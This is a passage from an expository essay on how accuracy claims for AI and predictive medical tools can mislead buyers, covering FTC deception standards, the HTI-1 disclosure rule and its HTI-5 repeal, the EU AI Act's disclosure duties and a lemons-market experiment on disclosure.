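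| "90% accurate at predicting whether patients will attend" | 90% of patients attend. Predicting that everyone will attend is just as accurate and identifies none of the absentees. |
| "98% accurate" | The test used research abstracts, and accuracy on other text is 74.5%. A customer with 100 abstracts and 900 marketing texts should expect about 77%. |
| "90% accurate on 100,000 images" | The images show only 500 people, with 200 images of each. |
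| "88.5% accurate on an independent test set" | The developers split one hospital's records at random, so a quarter of the test records belong to patients who were also in the training data. The tool is right on 99% of those and 85% of the rest. |
| "Outside researchers found that it catches 90% of cancers" | They tested version 1. Version 2, the one on sale, has a higher alarm threshold and catches 75%. |

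The fourth statement exaggerates the precision of the result. With 100,000 unrelated cases, the margin of error for 90% accuracy would be about 0.2 percentage points. But if the tool is either always right or always wrong about a given person, the 200 images of that person provide no more information than one. The test then effectively has only 500 cases, and the margin is about 2.6 points. For real tools, the margin is somewhere in between, since they may recognise a person in daylight but not at night.

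In the split-records example, calling the test "independent" hides two problems. The tool was trained on some of the same patients it was tested on, which raises its score by 3.5 points. Removing those patients would correct the score to 85%, but that figure would apply only to that hospital. Accuracy can fall much further at a new hospital, as it did for the sepsis model.

Old validation results can make a tool look worse than it is if an update has since improved it, as Epic's redesign did.

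A true and precise credential can also mislead customers who think it shows something else. Patients may mistake approval for proof of clinical validation, and doctors may mistake the cancer calculator's AUC for the share of patients it classifies correctly.

### Where fair persuasion ends

Any description of a tool leaves out most of the facts about it, and sellers naturally emphasize its strengths. One way to distinguish fair emphasis from deception is to extend the FTC's idea of materiality from decisions about buying a tool to decisions about how much to rely on it. Emphasis would then be legitimate if learning the omitted facts would not change how much users rely on the tool.

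Suppose a leaflet states that a tool was right for 90% of 1,000 patients, but leaves out that it was right for only 88% of those over 80. Few doctors would use the tool differently if they knew, so the omission is harmless. If the figure for patients over 80 were 60%, a doctor at a nursing home would have good reason to stop using the tool, and the leaflet would mislead that doctor. The leaflet might still be fair to a doctor who treats only younger adults.

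Researchers can test this standard. They could randomly give some doctors the short description and others the full one, then compare how much weight the two groups give to the tool's advice. The short description meets the standard if the weight is the same.

But users don't always respond to information as they should. The family doctors adjusted their estimates about as much with the calculator's credentials as without them. In an experiment on such doctors, even a badly misleading description might pass, because they would have ignored the missing facts too. Telling people about a weakness can even increase their reliance. Lai and Tan's subjects followed a model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. It is therefore better to ask what users would do if they understood the missing facts, though this is harder to measure because somebody has to decide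 what a sensible response would be.

A more basic objection is that no short description could pass. A tool has a version, a threshold, a test period and different results for many groups of patients, and almost any of these facts could matter to somebody. If a leaflet omits 50 facts, and each has an independent 2% chance of changing how much a particular doctor relies on the tool, there is a 64% chance that at least one would change it. A leaflet that included all 50 might be no better, because busy doctors would not read it.

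The law avoids this result by not requiring complete information. Under the FTC's statement, an omission isn't necessarily deceptive, even if customers would benefit from the missing information. Whether it is deceptive depends on the overall impression. In the Litton case, the FTC let the company use small print for a less important qualification, that the survey covered technicians who serviced Litton and one other brand.

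The direction of the error also helps distinguish a slanted leaflet from an incomplete one. If the 50 missing facts would lead some doctors to rely on the tool more and others less, the leaflet is only incomplete. If nearly all of those facts would reduce reliance, the seller has probably chosen what to leave out, and the leaflet will make doctors too trusting on average. A balanced leaflet can still badly mislead some doctors, like the one in the nursing home, so a seller who knows of a serious weakness should disclose it even if the other omissions balance out.

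It is also unclear how much knowledge a seller may assume. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors can be expected to understand, which seems to allow technical measures without explanation. But physicians often misread sensitivity, so a brochure that gives only that figure could mislead many of them. The FTC counts a claim as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable customers.

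The objection about length is weakest when one missing fact matters far more than the others. Workado could have corrected its most serious omission by adding "on research abstracts" after "98% accurate". Marketers would then have known that the figure did not apply to their own texts.

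## Rules that require validation to be disclosed: hospital software and the EU AI Act

Disclosure rules require developers to supply the evidence for a tool along with the tool, whereas consumer law usually applies after a misleading description has reached customers. The United States introduced such a rule for predictive tools in hospital software in January 2025 and will withdraw it on 28 December 2026. The European Union has adopted similar duties for a wider range of AI systems, but they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

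### From model cards to hospital software

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" with every machine-learning model. This short document describes the model's intended uses, the data behind it and its performance for different groups of people. A year later Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University adapted the idea for doctors and nurses. Their one-page "model facts" label, illustrated with a sepsis model, put directions for use and warnings next to the performance figures, much like a medicine label.

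The US government made a longer version compulsory through HTI-1, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for patient records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review. The rule covered any tool that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction or recommendation. Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) gives sepsis risk as an example and says many language models would probably be covered too.

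Software developers did not have to offer predictive tools, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, but those that did had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each one. Besides basic facts such as the tool's purpose and who paid for it, these included:

| Subject | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which patients the data included and excluded, their demographic make-up, and how relevant they were to the intended setting |
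| External validation | Where the outside data came from, who did the testing, how they did it, and the patients' demographic make-up |
| Performance | Validity and fairness on data from the original source and on outside data, and any studies of the tool's effect on patients |
| Known risks | Limitations, and the tasks, settings and patients for which staff should not use the tool |
| Maintenance | How often the developer checks and updates the tool, and how it performs on local data |

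For some items, including everything on external validation, developers could state that the information was not available. HTI-1 therefore required developers to disclose if nobody had validated a tool, but did not require anyone to validate it. It also let developers choose which performance measures to report, so they could report an AUC without the share of alerts that were correct.

The duty applied only to the company that supplied the record software, and only for tools it supplied itself. It did not have to obtain the same information about tools that a hospital had built or bought elsewhere. According to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*, ONC had also considered requiring the software to show when such information was missing, but dropped the idea.

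Users did not necessarily see the attributes beside a patient's risk score. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers had to describe the attributes in plain language but could put them on the screen, behind a further click or on a linked page. The regulation guaranteed access only to "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital could comply without giving every nurse access to them.

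### Are the cards complete?

Developers who write model cards voluntarily tend to omit the least flattering parts. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often.

Documentation for hospital software had similar gaps before HTI-1. In 2022, Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared Epic's documents for 12 of its predictive models with 15 published reporting guidelines and found that the typical document contained only about 39% of the applicable items. HTI-1 should have filled some of these gaps, but no published study seems to have counted how many cards listed external validation as unavailable.

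A card can mislead readers even when it is complete. A developer could have reported the Michigan researchers' AUC of 0.87 for Epic's first sepsis model under "validity on outside data" without breaking the rule, although most of that apparent accuracy came from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Readers may also misunderstand the figures, as physicians often do with sensitivity.

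### The case for and against repeal

In a rule called HTI-5, ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025, less than a year after hospitals began to receive the cards. ONC argued mainly that people did not use the cards. Software developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them, and ONC had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or edited one.

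That is weak evidence that nobody reads the cards. Software companies and hospitals have records of who opens them but are not required to publish those records. ONC's source for saying that clinicians lack interest was an April 2025 letter from the developers' trade association, which wanted the requirement removed and wrote only months after it took effect. But supporters of the cards produced no usage figures either.

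The California Department of Justice (2026) replied that hospitals wanted the information. In an inquiry that began in 2022, many California hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were ethical and unbiased, and had little information about how the tools worked. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. These findings show demand for information, but people may not read a document even if they value it. The department argued that ONC should improve the cards if they were hard to use.

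ONC's second argument was that the benefits had not appeared. When it introduced HTI-1, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis detection alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. For that to happen, a card must show that one model is worse than another, somebody at the hospital must read it, a better model must be available, and the hospital must switch. If each step happened half the time, given the ones before it, only one hospital in 16 would change models.

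The third step may be the hardest. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record software. A hospital is unlikely to replace its record system over one disappointing alert, although it can switch the alert off.

ONC also objected that HTI-1 burdened makers of certified software while other companies sold similar AI tools without the same duties. ONC said it lacked the authority to regulate them all alike. California answered that certified software reaches nearly every hospital, so even a partial rule matters. It added that repeal would shift work to hospitals, because a federal anti-discrimination rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age.

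ONC finalised HTI-5 in October 2026. It removed 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, down from the 34 it had proposed, but still abolished the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

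The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, the present value of saving $108.1 million every year forever, discounted at 7% a year (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). This estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show whether the cards alone cost more than they were worth.

ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the discrimination rule. But many tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic points out. For those tools, hospitals will have to ask for validation results themselves.

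### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not depend on voluntary certification. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or emergency care. Under Article 13, the provider (usually the developer) must give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must include:

- the system's intended purpose
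- the level of accuracy at which the provider tested and validated it, and which users can expect
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or put people's health, safety or rights at risk
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and information about the training, validation and testing data

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to state which accuracy measures they used. Unlike HTI-1, it also requires the accuracy to be appropriate for the system's purpose, although it sets no minimum.

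Under HTI-1, developers had to name whoever had tested the tool on outside data, but Articles 13 and 15 of the Act contain no such requirement. The Act also uses "validation" as software engineers commonly do. It defines validation data as data for evaluating and tuning a trained system, and allows providers to take them from the training set. A hospital buyer who reads "validated" in a system's instructions could therefore assume an outside test when the provider means a step in development. Article 10 does require data that take account of where people will use the system, which should prevent some of the worst mismatches between the data and the setting.

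Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Court-ordered warnings about risk scores did not change laypeople's bail decisions, so awareness alone may have little effect. Article 14 does not prescribe a method, so a provider could go beyond a written warning, for example by having users record their own judgement before they see the system's output.

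None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems and a year later for those built into regulated products, which included many medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products. One reason for the delay was to give companies access to the technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

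A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems have a separate deadline. In 2029, a hospital could therefore own two similar tools and have the required instructions for only one.

### Why sellers may not disclose on their own

Repealing a disclosure rule would matter little if good developers published their results anyway. Economists have an argument for why they would. Suppose four companies sell tools that are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% accurate, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If all stay silent, buyers assume each tool has the average accuracy, 75%, so the first two companies gain by disclosing. Buyers then assume that the silent ones average 65%, so the company with the 70% tool discloses too. Only the company with the 60% tool is left, and buyers can infer from its silence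 that its tool is the worst.

In practice, this "unravelling" often stops early. Testing costs money, and sellers can choose a flattering measure or hide a bad result among details. Buyers may also fail to see missing information as a bad sign. In the survey about a rash, patients were no less likely to choose an AI trained on skewed data than one whose training data was undisclosed.

When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, the bad ones can drive out the good. The economist George Akerlof described this in 1970 using the example of used cars, where the bad ones are called "lemons". Buyers who fear a lemon offer less, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the share of lemons rises.

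*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how disclosure affects people's choices in such a market. Participants did three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied the share of lemons and what participants could see about the systems' quality. One group saw nothing, another saw an accuracy score, and a third saw both an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well a system would generalise to new cases.

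Without any information, participants delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. The accuracy score did not change how often they delegated, but it helped them choose better systems, enough to offset twice as many lemons. This benefit shrank when lemons dominated the market.

An incomplete label may fail in a market with many bad systems. Suppose every good system has a high accuracy score, but so do half of the bad ones, because their developers tested them on unusually easy cases.

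| Lemons among ten systems | Chance of picking a lemon at random | Chance of picking a lemon among systems with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1 in 9, or 11% |
| 4 | 40% | 2 in 8, or 25% |
| 8 | 80% | 4 in 6, or 67% |

With eight lemons, a buyer who trusts a high score will still usually get a lemon and may do better without AI. Erlei and colleagues also found that participants became worse at using the scores as lemons became more common.

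The researchers tested full disclosure only in the market with the most lemons. Participants there avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58% of their decisions, although the good systems were right 90% of the time. They lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. That loss is plausible for people who can barely do the task themselves. If they were right half the time on the other 42% of decisions, their accuracy would be 0.58 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.50, or 73%, which is 19% below 90%.

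Erlei and colleagues conclude that simple, enforceable disclosure may work better than complex reporting, but their evidence is mixed. People with full disclosure in the worst market did as well, on average, as people with only the accuracy score in the best one, so the extra information may have made up for a much larger share of lemons. Full disclosure in this experiment also meant just two scores, so the results are weak evidence about a card with 31 items.

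The scores were also honest, whereas real sellers decide which tests to run and how to report them. Erlei and colleagues warn that a disclosure rule has to prevent sellers from gaming the results. They cite public report cards on health care providers, which influenced patients' choices but also gave providers a reason to avoid difficult patients. A developer could similarly improve a required accuracy figure by testing on easy cases or choosing a lenient definition of sepsis. A rule that specified the definition and the type of test would make this harder.

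### A report for the purchaser, a sentence for the clinician

Much of the dispute over HTI-5 comes from treating hospital staff as one audience. ONC based its argument mainly on what happens during care, when a doctor has seconds to respond to an alert. Nonalgorithmic reports that some public commenters pointed instead to the teams that buy a hospital's software, govern its use and check its safety.

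These teams can read a long document using far less staff time. If a card takes ten minutes to read and 600 doctors and nurses receive a tool's alerts, they would need 100 hours in total to read it, while a committee of five would need less than one. The committee could then reject the tool, raise the alert threshold or limit the alerts to certain wards, which would protect patients even if no clinician saw the card.

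The committee could also shorten the card to what a clinician needs during a shift. For Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, it might read "About one patient in eight with an alert has sepsis, and the model misses two in three cases." The first figure would discourage staff from treating every alert as a diagnosis, and the second from assuming that a patient without an alert is free of sepsis. Clinicians might not act on such a sentence, since the description of the cancer calculator had no detectable effect on how far family doctors followed it. However, that description was favourable and contained no such figures.

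A committee needs the skill to question what it reads. Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated the models' accuracy on local data, but only 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals without the staff for such tests depend most on the developer's card and will probably lose most from the repeal.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has little bargaining power. The small hospital could still benefit if large customers demand the cards, because a developer that has written one can share it with everybody at almost no cost.

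The essay also recommends that hospitals record how often staff overrule a tool. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). These were not necessarily all AI errors, because some requests may have needed a human decision. But a hospital that found a similar rate in its own records would know where to look for problems, and it could not get that information from a card written before the tool was installed.
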